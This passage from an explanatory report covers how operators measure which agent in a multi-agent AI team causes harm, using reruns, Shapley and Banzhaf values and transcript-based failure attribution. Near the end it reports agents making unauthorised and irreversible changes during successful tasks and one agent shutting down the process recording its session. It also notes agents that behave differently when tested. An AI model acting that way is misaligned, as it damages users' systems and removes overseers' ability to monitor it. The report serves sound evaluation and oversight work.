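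Grading episodes by severity keeps that distinction, but its benefit is limited. Suppose a minor exposure scores 1 point and a serious leak 100. One agent causes ten minor exposures per 100 episodes, and another causes one serious leak per 1,000. Both average 10 points per 100 episodes, but after 1,000 episodes the standard error on that average is about 1 point for the first agent and 10 for the second. If the scores reflect how bad the harm is, rare disasters again dominate both the total and its uncertainty.

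Near misses are much more common than harm. If an agent doubles their rate from 10% to 20%, the operator needs only about 200 episodes in each group to detect it. The equivalent in hockey is shots, which are about ten times as common as goals. When Macdonald rated players on shots, the standard errors for leading attackers fell from about 0.20 goals per 60 minutes to about 0.07. The ratings were also more consistent from season to season.

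However, some players' ratings changed a lot when they were based on shots instead of goals. Chris Higgins's defending went from being worth 10 goals a season to nothing, and Andrei Markov's overall rating went from +13 to −3. Macdonald, who presented both sets of ratings, acknowledges that the shot-based ones don't account for a player's shooting ability. But goals conceded depend partly on the goalkeeper, so the goal-based ratings could be the misleading ones.

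A near-miss measure misleads when agents differ in how often their near misses turn into harm. Suppose the operator counts every leak a coder writes, whether or not the reviewer catches it:

| | Coder D | Coder E |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks written per 100 features | 15 | 5 |
| Leaks the reviewer catches | 14 | 2 |
| Leaks that reach customers | 1 | 3 |

Coder E exposes customers' data three times as often as coder D. Coder D looks three times as harmful, though, because it makes many obvious mistakes, while coder E's are fewer and subtle.

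The same measure fails for reviewers. In the original coder-and-reviewer example, one reviewer caught 9 of the coder's 15 leaks and the other caught 12. Counting all the leaks written would show no difference between the reviewers, and counting only those caught would make the better reviewer look worse because its count would be higher.

Medical researchers accept a substitute outcome only if it predicts the real one in the patients concerned, and Kaur recommends the same standard for AI safety tests. The operator can check whether agents with more near misses also cause more harm. This check requires harm data from several agents in the same role, and a new agent may still make a different kind of mistake.

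### Making harm more common in tests

A well-chosen test can replace thousands of ordinary episodes. Kaur considers a test that a dangerous model would fail 90% of the time and a safe model 10%. Passing it once shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, the same shift would take about 4,400 harmless outputs if the choice is between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If both models would fail the test 90% of the time, passing would not help the evaluator tell which one is being tested. The operator therefore has to try the test on agents already known to be safe or dangerous.

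*Importance sampling* makes harm more common by altering the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) created an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity, sampled outputs from that version, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful output that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as one hundredth of an output. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

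*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops a related method. It notes that a failure with a probability of one in a billion could happen many times if more than a billion people ran agents at once. Both methods estimate how often one model fails on a given prompt. Applying them to a team would mean multiplying together the weights of all the agents' outputs over a long episode, and the resulting weights could be very uneven. Altering a model's internal activity also requires access that suppliers of closed models rarely give.

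Splitting an episode into stages needs no such access. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the idea, known as multilevel splitting, back to 1951. If a coder writes leaks in 5% of features and the reviewer misses 2% of those, the harm rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. The operator can run fewer full episodes by keeping the features that contain leaks and running the reviewer on them again. From 4,000 features, the operator would expect about 200 leaks and only four misses. Reviewing each leak ten times would give about 40 misses, although repeated reviews of one leak provide less information than reviews of ten different leaks. Without the repeated reviews, calculating the two shares separately saves no episodes, because their product is the observed harm rate.

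## Removing or replacing an agent and running the episode again

Episode records cover only the lineups that ran. An operator, unlike a sports league, can also rerun the same task with one agent removed or replaced. Like random rotation, this keeps an engineer's reasons for picking a lineup from distorting the result.

### How to run the comparison

The operator starts with a fixed set of tasks that resembles the team's real work. Rerunning only the tasks that went wrong would make almost any change look good. Suppose every feature has the same 6% chance of leaking data, so that about 60 of 1,000 features leak. If the operator reran those 60 tasks with the same agents, only about four would leak again.

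The operator then chooses a change to test, such as removing the agent, replacing its model or rewriting its instructions. It should be the change the operator is considering in practice. Everything else stays the same, including the other agents' versions, the tools, the data and how harm is scored.

The operator has to rerun the unchanged team as well as the changed one, because the original result is a poor benchmark on its own. Suppose a team leaked data on one task, and a rerun with a different coder did not. If the original team leaks on that task in 30% of its runs, a rerun with the same coder would also have had a 70% chance of being harmless. The operator has to run both teams many times to measure the effect on a single task. If the goal is to estimate an average effect across tasks, it is usually better to use those runs on more tasks, because repeating one task doesn't show how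 the team handles other work.

In the earlier example, 1,000 features would contain about 60 leaks with the present reviewer and 30 with its substitute. The present reviewer's contribution is therefore +3 leaks per 100 features, with a standard error of about 0.9 leaks per 100 if the coder writes new features for each reviewer.

### Restarting from a saved point

Some of that uncertainty arises because the coder writes different leaks each time. The operator can avoid this by saving the coder's 1,000 features and giving the same ones to both reviewers. If the substitute catches every leak that the present reviewer catches, plus 30 more, the standard error falls to about 0.5. If the two reviewers miss entirely different leaks, it stays at about 0.9. Either way, the operator doesn't have to run the planner and the coder again.

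Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State* that such a restart is exact when the log contains everything that affects what happens next, including messages, tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts, and the operator restores all of it. If one part of the system is random, the operator can resample it, which adds noise but no bias. If anything else affects the outcome, such as a website that has changed since the first run, the restart carries no guarantee.

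Chen et al. estimate the value of single messages by restarting from a saved point. They sample several messages that the same agent might have written there and let the rest of the team finish the task after each one. In a team of two agents solving mathematics problems, four runs per message ranked the messages almost as reliably as 16. Rankings from four runs had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16, compared with 0.73 between two separate 16-run rankings. The correlation was only 0.29 for a model trained to predict the messages' values.

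This method compares a message with others the same agent might have written, so it cannot measure the agent's contribution to the harm rate. The credits for an agent's messages average zero, even if it is a coder that leaks data in every feature.

A simulation allows even closer comparisons, because the operator can also repeat the random events. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) measured how much burning each simulated firefighter prevented in one step by replaying the step without that firefighter's work. When the two versions used different random draws for the fire's spread, the variance of the estimates was 934 times larger than when they used the same draws. Nearly half of the estimates made with different draws were negative, although firefighting could never increase the burning in this simulation. Operators of language-model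 agents can seldom repeat the random events, because they usually cannot make a supplier's model repeat its random choices exactly.

### Difference rewards and learned substitutes for reruns

Researchers who train teams of agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, have long had to divide one shared score among the agents. Moghaddasi traces the classic solution, the *difference reward*, to a 1999 paper by Wolpert and Tumer:

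*difference reward = team's reward − reward the team would have received had the agent not acted*

In 2007 Tumer and Agogino calculated each agent's contribution by running an air traffic simulator one extra time per agent. But many systems can't return to an earlier moment, and the extra runs take a lot of computation. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues therefore introduced COMA, a method that trains a model called a *critic* to predict the team's result for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus a *counterfactual baseline*, which is the average prediction over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one.

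Moghaddasi compared the two approaches on teams of eight simulated firefighting agents. Training with difference rewards from replays cut the average burn score from 26.6% to 20.9%. Training with a critic's credit gave 27.0%, no better than giving every agent the same reward. The four critics he examined predicted the team's results well, explaining 91% to 95% of the variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured from replays. In many cases all 20 possible actions led to the same result in every replay, but the critic still gave some actions more credit than others.

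A model that accurately predicts a team's harm rate may therefore still attribute harm to the wrong agent. But even 256 replays of each action left too much noise to rank one agent's actions.

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) also uses a learned model instead of rerunning episodes. The method fits a causal model to a team's logs, replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline such as random behaviour, and simulates how the other agents would respond. It took less than a second per dataset in a test on 90 episodes from four simulated settings. As evidence of accuracy, Weinberg reports an average attribution of 5.07 with a standard deviation below 0.05. These figures measure the size and consistency of the estimates, which could be consistent but wrong. A model fitted to logs also has no data on situations missing from them, so it cannot separate the effects of agents that have always worked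 together.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest use of reruns is *leave-one-out*, the change in the team's outcome when the operator removes or replaces one agent and keeps all the others. It works well when agents do different jobs, but it can fail badly when they duplicate each other. Suppose two monitors watch for leaks, and each catches the same ones:

| Monitors running | Harmful episodes per 100 |
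|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Either one alone | 2 |
| Both | 2 |

Removing either monitor alone leaves the harm rate at 2 episodes per 100, so leave-one-out gives each monitor a contribution of 0. An operator who switched both off as useless would have eight more harmful episodes per 100. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a review of methods for explaining a model's predictions, describes the same problem with a model's inputs. Removing correlated inputs one at a time can make each look unimportant even when the group matters a great deal.

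The *Shapley value* avoids this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the operator could assemble the team. The monitor that joins first lowers the harm rate from 10 to 2, a contribution of −8, and the one that joins second changes nothing. Each monitor comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is (−8 + 0) / 2 = −4, or four fewer harmful episodes per 100.

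For a team of *n* agents, the Shapley value of agent *i* is:

*φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [h(S + i) − h(S)] / C(n − 1, s)*

The sum runs over every lineup *S* that the other agents can form, including the empty one. *h(S)* is that lineup's harm rate, *s* is the number of agents in it, and *C(n − 1, s)* is the number of lineups of that size. The formula averages the agent's effect over lineups of each size, then averages those results across sizes.

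The Shapley values of all the agents add up to the difference in harm between the full team and no team. Agents that always have the same effect get equal values, and an agent that never makes a difference gets zero. Shapley values can also divide the combined effect in the earlier case, where replacing the coder would prevent 2 harmful episodes per 100, replacing the reviewer would prevent 3, and replacing both would prevent only 4. The coder's replacement prevents 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −1.5. The reviewer's replacement gets −2.5, which brings the total to −4.

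Dividing the credit, however, does not predict the effect of removing an agent. Each monitor's value is −4, but removing one of them would not change the outcome. An operator deciding whether to switch off one monitor should use leave-one-out, then measure again before switching off the other, whose leave-one-out contribution will have changed from 0 to −8. The second monitor may still be worth keeping in case the first breaks down.

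The Shapley value also takes far more lineups to calculate. For five agents, leave-one-out needs 6 lineups and an exact Shapley value needs 32. For 20 agents, the numbers are 21 and more than a million. Analysts can instead sample some of the possible orders, but even this can take too much computation. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that sampling was impractical for a simulation with 1,000 agents, because 1,000 sampled orders would have taken a million evaluations per run.

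*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) reduces the error by sampling lineups in pairs. If one lineup has agents 1 and 3 out of five, the other has agents 2, 4 and 5. The paper also derives margins of error for the result, which an operator can use to decide when to stop sampling.

### How regression relates to these values

A regression on episode records also averages an agent's effect over different lineups, and the average depends on the mix of lineups in the records. If all lineups are equally common, each agent's coefficient estimates its *Banzhaf value*, which is its effect averaged equally over all the lineups that the other agents can form. *Explaining by Removing* credits this result to Hammer and Holzman. An operator can get records with this even mix by including each agent in a random half of the episodes, independently of the others.

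With two monitors, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are both −4. They differ once the operator adds a third identical monitor:

| | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two monitors | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Each of three monitors | 0 | −2 | −2.7 |
| Total for three monitors | 0 | −6 | −8 |

The other two monitors can form four lineups, and the third reduces harm in only one of these, when neither of them is running. Its Banzhaf value is −8 / 4 = −2. The three monitors' values total −6, which falls short of the 8 harmful episodes they prevent together, because Banzhaf values do not have to add up to the team's total. For the same reason, the regression wrongly predicts a harm rate of 6 with no monitors and 0 with all three, when the true rates are 10 and 2.

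Analysts can also obtain Shapley values from a regression. They force its predictions to match the harm rates of the empty and the full team exactly, and give every other lineup this weight:

*weight = (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))*

With ten agents, the regression gives a lineup of one agent 70 times the weight of a lineup of five. If the regression uses only the full team and the lineups with one agent missing, it gives the same results as leave-one-out.

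Ordinary episode records seldom match any of these designs. Suppose an operator switches off each of the two monitors in a random 10% of episodes. The other monitor is running in 90% of episodes, so each coefficient is only 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8. An operator who switched off identical monitors in a random half of episodes would get −4, and both results would be correct. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) covers averages of this kind. Anyone who reports a coefficient should say how often each lineup ran.

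Banzhaf values have an advantage when the harm rates are noisy. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a study of how to value individual training examples, proves that within a family of methods that includes all three in the table, Banzhaf values tolerate the largest errors in the underlying scores before two examples that clearly differ in value swap ranks. This is because Banzhaf values weight every lineup equally, which limits the influence of an error in any one lineup's score. Leave-one-out, by contrast, relies heavily on the full team's rate for every agent's result.

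### The ranking depends on the change

Lu and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for teams of language-model agents. Their teams had four or five specialised workers, sometimes with an orchestrator, and all the agents in the main experiments used GPT-5.4. The tasks came from PlanCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game), WorkBench (office work), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each lineup attempted 100 tasks three times. The outcome was task success, so a negative effect means the team did worse.

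One study removed agents, replaced their models, rewrote their instructions with an automatic tool, and asked a model to guess what would happen without an agent. These four methods produced different rankings of the agents. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it did the most damage, with a Shapley value between −16 and −34 percentage points. Replacing the orchestrator's model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B changed success by only −4 to +3 points, so the teams needed an orchestrator but not that particular model in the role.

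An agent can be essential to a team and still offer little room for improvement, as the coder in the programming team was. It was the only agent that could write code, so removing it lowered success by more than 60 points in the two setups without an orchestrator. Replacing its model also lowered success in every setup, but rewriting its instructions raised success by only 2 or 3 points.

An operator who wants to know where better instructions would help should therefore test rewritten ones. Lu and colleagues rewrote the instructions of one agent per team. Average success across all the tasks was 44.2% when they chose the agent by its Shapley value for removal, and 48.0% when they chose it by leave-one-out tests of rewritten instructions.

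Asking a model to guess the effect of removing an agent was cheap but unreliable. On PlanCraft, one round of leave-one-out guesses cost about $3, compared with $213 for real runs, but the guesses disagreed with the real results in 30% to 52% of cases. Most of these errors were predictions of success when the team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and neither self-criticism nor a majority vote of three answers consistently helped. Such guesses are best treated as suggestions for what to rerun.

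Leave-one-out did better as a shortcut. Methods that run many lineups used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that suppliers charge for. The average correlation between leave-one-out's rankings and the Shapley rankings ranged from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82 for removal. When the researchers changed agents in the order each ranking suggested, the average success rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower with leave-one-out than with Shapley.

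The agreement was much weaker on WorkBench, where two agents had the same role. The correlation for removal fell as low as 0.10 there, because the full team barely needed most of its agents and so leave-one-out gave them values near zero. This matters more for safety, because someone who sees the two monitors both ranked at zero has no warning against removing both.

The study also ran far too few episodes to measure rare harm. It used 300 episodes per lineup, enough to detect only large effects, such as the loss of 16 points or more from removing an orchestrator.

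### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that discusses patients' cases. It includes a triage doctor, specialists, a lead physician and reviewers, all running on GPT-5-mini. The researchers replaced the model behind one role at a time with Qwen 3.5 27B, then measured the team's accuracy on 100 diagnostic questions and its score on 200 questions about medical ethics.

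The roles ranked in almost opposite orders on accuracy and on the ethics score. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 percentage points, the largest gain for any role. Some roles helped on both measures. For example, replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

The researchers then replaced the model in three roles that seemed to lower the ethics score while adding little to accuracy: the specialists, the triage doctor and a reviewer that checks the doctors' reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points and accuracy held steady. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The roles were useful, but some of the models were apparently a poor fit for them.

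The changes in accuracy are too small to rank the roles with confidence, since one point is a single question out of 100. The ethics score is an imperfect measure of harm, because it measures how well the team answers exam questions, not how it treats patients. Still, an operator who tuned this team for accuracy alone could easily have kept the models that lowered its ethics score.

### When a rerun gives the wrong answer

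If a team stops working when an agent is removed, it also stops leaking data, so the operator should record how many tasks each version of the team completes. If removing the orchestrator cuts the number of finished features from 90 to 30 per 100 and the number of leaks from 6 to 2, the team still leaks just as often per finished feature.

Even when the team keeps working, removing an agent changes what the others read. A coder that usually receives a plan may behave oddly without one. Chen and colleagues prove that this can shift the estimate by an amount that extra runs will not reduce. The shift belongs in the result if the operator intends to run the team without a planner. If another planner would take over, the operator should include that planner in the rerun.

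Reruns also require an environment that the operator can reset. An agent cannot unsend an email to a customer, and the customer may answer differently the second time. Rerunning a harmful episode on live systems could also repeat the harm. The operator can instead use a copy of the database and recorded tool results, but recordings work only while the agents make the same requests. A replacement coding agent may open a file that the original never opened, and the recording won't include that file's contents.

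Agents may also behave differently in a test. An agent that notices fake customer names might take more care, or less because nothing seems to be at stake. The operator can check for this by comparing the unchanged team's harm rate in reruns with its rate on similar live tasks. If the team causes harm in 6 of every 100 live episodes but only 2 of every 100 reruns, contributions measured in the reruns probably do not apply to live tasks. This check cannot cover a replacement agent that has never worked on live tasks, so the operator should keep counting harmful episodes after the switch.

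Reruns take many model calls, and each change alters everything the later agents read and write. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes calculating Shapley values from a single transcript instead. A model traces each point in the team's final answer back to the agents that supplied or reworked it, and the credit is divided among them. In a team of three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than running every lineup, and the two methods ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81). In more complicated teams, however, some agents contributed little to the answer but did serious damage when they failed.

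## Reading transcripts to find the responsible agent

After a harmful episode, the operator usually has a transcript, and reading it takes far fewer resources than running the team again. *Failure attribution* uses the transcript of one failed episode to identify the agent that caused the failure, and often the *decisive step*, the action that decided the outcome.

The team's score is not enough to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, because a leak produces the same score whether the coder introduced it in step 3 or step 30. Even a method that needs no labelled examples of decisive steps, such as the one in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), needs full transcripts of failed episodes.

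Naming a culprit in each failed episode does not measure average effects either. In the original coder-and-reviewer example, there were six leaks per 100 features, and the coder made the first mistake in all of them. A tally of first mistakes would therefore attribute no leaks to the reviewer, even though using the substitute reviewer would halve the number of leaks.

### The Who&When dataset

Most research on failure attribution uses Who&When, a set of 184 failed episodes that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The episodes come from 127 teams that tried to answer questions by searching the web, reading files or running code. A program assembled 126 of these teams, and their transcripts have at most ten steps. The other team, Magentic-One, has five hand-designed agents, and its transcripts have up to 130 steps.

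An error is decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the later actions follow from the correction, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

*decisive step = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success*

Suppose a coder writes a customer's password into a public file in step 4 and the reviewer approves the file in step 9. Correcting either action would prevent the leak, so the rule selects step 4, the earlier one, and attributes the leak to the coder.

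Three experts divided up the transcripts and labelled them. Each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels. They discussed these until they agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per transcript. The experts did not rerun the episodes, so the labels are their judgements of what would have happened.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the transcripts in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model is given the whole transcript. In the step-by-step method, it is given one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In binary search, it chooses the half of the transcript that seems to contain the error, then repeats the choice within that half. The table shows how often each method was correct when the model was not given the right answer to the team's question.

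| Method | Program-built teams: agent | Program-built teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

GPT-4o was better at naming the responsible agent when it saw the whole transcript, but on the short transcripts all three methods found the decisive step less often than random guessing would. On the longest transcripts, they almost never found it. An approximate location may still be useful to an engineer, and on Magentic-One's transcripts the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time.

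### More accurate readers

Experts can't label transcripts fast enough to produce the number needed to train a model. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 2,000 labelled transcripts automatically, in two ways. For failed episodes, a model given the right answer corrected one action at a time, starting with the first, and the team continued from the corrected step. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive step. For successful episodes, the researchers planted a fault in one step and kept the transcript if the team then failed.

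Labels from reruns can be wrong, because a rerun may succeed by chance. If a team would succeed in 20% of reruns without any correction, five useless corrections would have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. The search would stop at the first success and label the wrong step. Planted faults avoid this problem but may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Training on these labels still helped a good deal. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B, working without the right answers, found 6% of the decisive steps for program-built teams and 3% for Magentic-One. The trained version, AgenTracer-8B, found 37% and 21%.

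*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLocate, in which one model names an agent and a step, and three evaluators with different instructions review its answer. The evaluators then vote, and votes stated with more confidence count for more. The researchers then train the first model on the reviews. With a Qwen model of similar size to AgenTracer's, AgentLocate named the right agent in 69% of episodes from program-built teams and the right step in 38%. The test included only 42 transcripts, so the 95% interval for the agent figure runs from about 55% to 83%.

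The highest step accuracies on Who&When come from two studies published in October 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), presents a method called EMFA. It has GPT-4o work backwards from the wrong answer, tracing which steps used information from which earlier ones. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From these it picks at most four candidate errors and judges whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer, without rerunning the episode. Similar guesses often proved wrong when researchers compared the guessed effect of removing an agent with the effect of actually removing it.

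Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models with the transcripts:

| Reader | Program-built teams: agent | Program-built teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
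| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The best methods now identify the responsible agent in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of episodes, but they find the exact step in only about half of the short transcripts and two-fifths of the long ones. Small differences in the table mean little because some of the samples are small. EMFA's results cover all 184 transcripts, while the percentages for the last three models correspond to 63 transcripts from program-built teams and 28 from Magentic-One. Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by only one transcript in finding Magentic-One's decisive steps.

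Scores also depend on the test set. *BLADE* (2026) averaged 57.6% step-level accuracy across five sets of natural and planted failures, but the plain all-at-once method reached 52.0% on the same sets.

Some models' internal activity appears to contain more information about the error than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. For a model with seven billion parameters, the classifier found 48% of the decisive steps in transcripts from teams built by a program, compared with 14% for the best prompt. This approach works only with models whose internal activity the operator can access.

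### Missing inputs and late symptoms

Part of the difficulty is that Who&When's transcripts record what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. If a coder breaks a security rule, the transcript may not show whether the planner ever passed the rule on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of Who&When's cases.

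One study collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and inputs. The best method that didn't rerun any of the episode identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When given only the agents' outputs, the same method's accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Rerunning parts of the episode raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, a smaller gain than the 13 points from having complete records. Operators who want to investigate failures should therefore log everything each agent receives.

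Early errors are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's episodes, accuracy was 8% for decisive steps in the first third of the transcript and 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later agent acts on it. Xia and colleagues found that readers often blame agents that check results or retrieve information late in an episode, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. They call this *visibility bias*.

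Such a bias does not average out over many episodes. Suppose the coder caused 60 of 100 harmful episodes and the reviewer caused 40. A reader that blames the reviewer for 18 of the coder's failures, and makes no other mistakes, is right about 82 of the 100 episodes but attributes 42 to the coder and 58 to the reviewer.

The Who&When study found its methods more useful for tallying errors by agent than for judging single cases, since all three identified the Magentic-One agent with the most decisive errors, the web surfer. But the web surfer is also one of the agents readers most often blame wrongly, so the tallies may have been right partly because of this bias.

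### Disagreement about the culprit

Who&When assumes that each failure has one decisive step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 transcripts. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

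In and colleagues conclude that models scored poorly on earlier tests mostly because those tests accepted only one answer. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers matched the experts' various views well. The single-answer rule is probably only part of the explanation, because a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass. Experts may agree more when they have to choose a single step. Chen, Wang and colleagues had their annotators do this, and before any discussion their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

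Experts who agree on the facts can still name different agents if they follow different rules. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame a reviewer that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the team could still have recovered until then. In the password example, their rule selects the reviewer's approval in step 9, whereas Who&When's selects the coder's mistake in step 4. In the coder-and-reviewer example, the coder would be responsible for all six leaks under Who&When's rule, and the reviewer would be under theirs. An operator who counts culprits has to state which rule was used, and a count under either rule can't replace estimates of the agents' contributions.

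Other researchers allow for more than one responsible agent. *AUDITA* (2026) gives each agent a share of the responsibility and, in simulated accidents involving several robots, compares the shares with the results of exact reruns. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a test with a clinical rehabilitation team and a financial trading team, in which the reader must say whether each agent was at fault. An answer counts only if it is right about every agent. These formats suit harm with several causes better than naming a single agent does.

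### Harm in successful episodes

Most of these studies define failure as a wrong answer or an unfinished task, but an agent can finish its task and still do damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. They did both in 11.4% of runs, so an investigator who read only the failed runs would miss three-quarters of the runs with unauthorised changes. Some tasks were deliberately ambiguous, but on the 156 clear ones, 4.1% of the successful runs still did damage.

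*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three-quarters were irreversible. In one run, the agent shut down the process recording its session, and the task still counted as solved. Operators should keep the recording software where the agents cannot access it.

To find the source of harm, the operator can keep Who&When's definition of the decisive step but replace task failure with the harm score. The decisive step is then the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the harm. Whoever reads the transcript needs to know each agent's permissions and the rules it had to follow, while the right answer to the team's question no longer helps much.

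Models may be better at checking such rules than at tracing wrong answers. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a model flagged 32 runs of airline tasks in which GPT-5 earned full marks but appeared to break procedure. The researchers confirmed 30 of them. In the other two, the model had attributed to GPT-5 something the simulated environment did. These counts don't measure how many violations the model missed.

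### Combining transcripts with outcomes

Transcripts can also improve estimates of an agent's average contribution. Rosenbaum did something similar with his noisy basketball ratings. He ran a second regression that predicted players' adjusted plus-minus from recorded actions, such as points, steals and turnovers. He then averaged the two ratings for each player:

*overall rating = a × adjusted plus-minus + (1 − a) × rating predicted from actions*

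Rosenbaum chose the weight *a*, between 10% and 90%, that gave the smallest standard error. If a player's plus-minus rating was noisy, his blended rating therefore depended more on his recorded actions. Of the 20 highest-rated players after blending, Rosenbaum considered only one a real oddity.

The second regression also showed that steals and blocks were worth more than analysts usually assumed, and rebounds less. For AI agents, a similar regression could test whether a suspicious-looking action predicts harm. If agents that make many unsafe tool calls cause no more harm than others, the regression will give unsafe tool calls a weight near zero.

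Suppose an operator has dozens of coding agents and counts two features in their transcripts, unsafe tool calls and missed warnings. A regression of the agents' estimated contributions on these counts gives:

*predicted contribution = −1.0 + 0.2 × unsafe tool calls + 0.3 × missed warnings*

All figures are per 100 episodes. In the four-lineup example, agent B's estimated contribution compared with its replacement was 0, with a standard error of 3.0. If B's transcripts contain six unsafe tool calls and six missed warnings, its predicted contribution is −1.0 + 1.2 + 1.8 = +2.0. This prediction is the starting guess, or *prior*.

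If the prediction has a standard error of 1.5 and the two errors are independent, the best weight for the outcome-based estimate is:

*a = 1.5² / (3.0² + 1.5²) = 0.2*

The blended estimate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = +1.6, with a standard error of about 1.3. Its 95% interval runs from −1.0 to +4.2, which is less than half as wide as the original interval of −5.9 to +5.9. The operator should leave B out when fitting the regression that predicts B's contribution, to keep the errors roughly independent.

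A biased reader can undo this improvement. Suppose B usually finishes the features that A starts, and five of the six missed warnings were A's, but the reader blames B because the consequences appear in B's steps. With the correct count of one missed warning, B's predicted contribution would be +0.5 and the blended estimate +0.4. The bias adds 1.2 harmful episodes per 100 to B's estimate and makes A look safer than it is. The standard error would not reflect this bias.

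Recording more outcomes can reduce the bias in the blended estimate, but reading more transcripts with the same bias does not. With 16 times as many episodes, the standard error of B's outcome-based estimate falls from 3.0 to 0.75, the weight *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the bias in the blended estimate shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3. The bias shrinks only if the standard error used for the transcript-based prediction stays at 1.5. If the operator assumes that it also falls to a quarter, *a* stays at 0.2 and the bias stays at 1.2.

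Rosenbaum avoided that mistake by assuming that game statistics miss 15% of what players contribute, however many games he observed. An operator should assume a similar minimum error in transcript-based predictions.

If a reader adds five false missed warnings to every agent's count, the regression's intercept falls by 1.5 to compensate, so the error does no damage. Errors do damage when they affect some agents more than others. To measure these errors, the operator can plant the same number of faults in each agent's work, as AgenTracer did in successful episodes, and count how often the reader blames the wrong agent.

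It also helps to hide the outcome from the reader and give it a random sample of all episodes. A reader told that data leaked will probably look harder for a missed warning. The same leak would then count against the agent twice, once in the harm score and once in the transcript features. Software can count some features, such as calls to forbidden tools, without judging who was at fault.

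## Harm that arises only from a combination of agents

Some harm takes two agents to cause. Suppose agent A sometimes copies customers' records into a team's shared notes, and agent B turns the shared notes into public help pages. A's replacement leaves the records out, and B's replacement deletes them before publishing. Data therefore leaks only when A and B work together. If the operator runs all four lineups equally often, the ordinary additive regression gets every one of them wrong:

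| Lineup | Harm rate per 100 | Additive prediction | Prediction with an interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| A without B | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B without A | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

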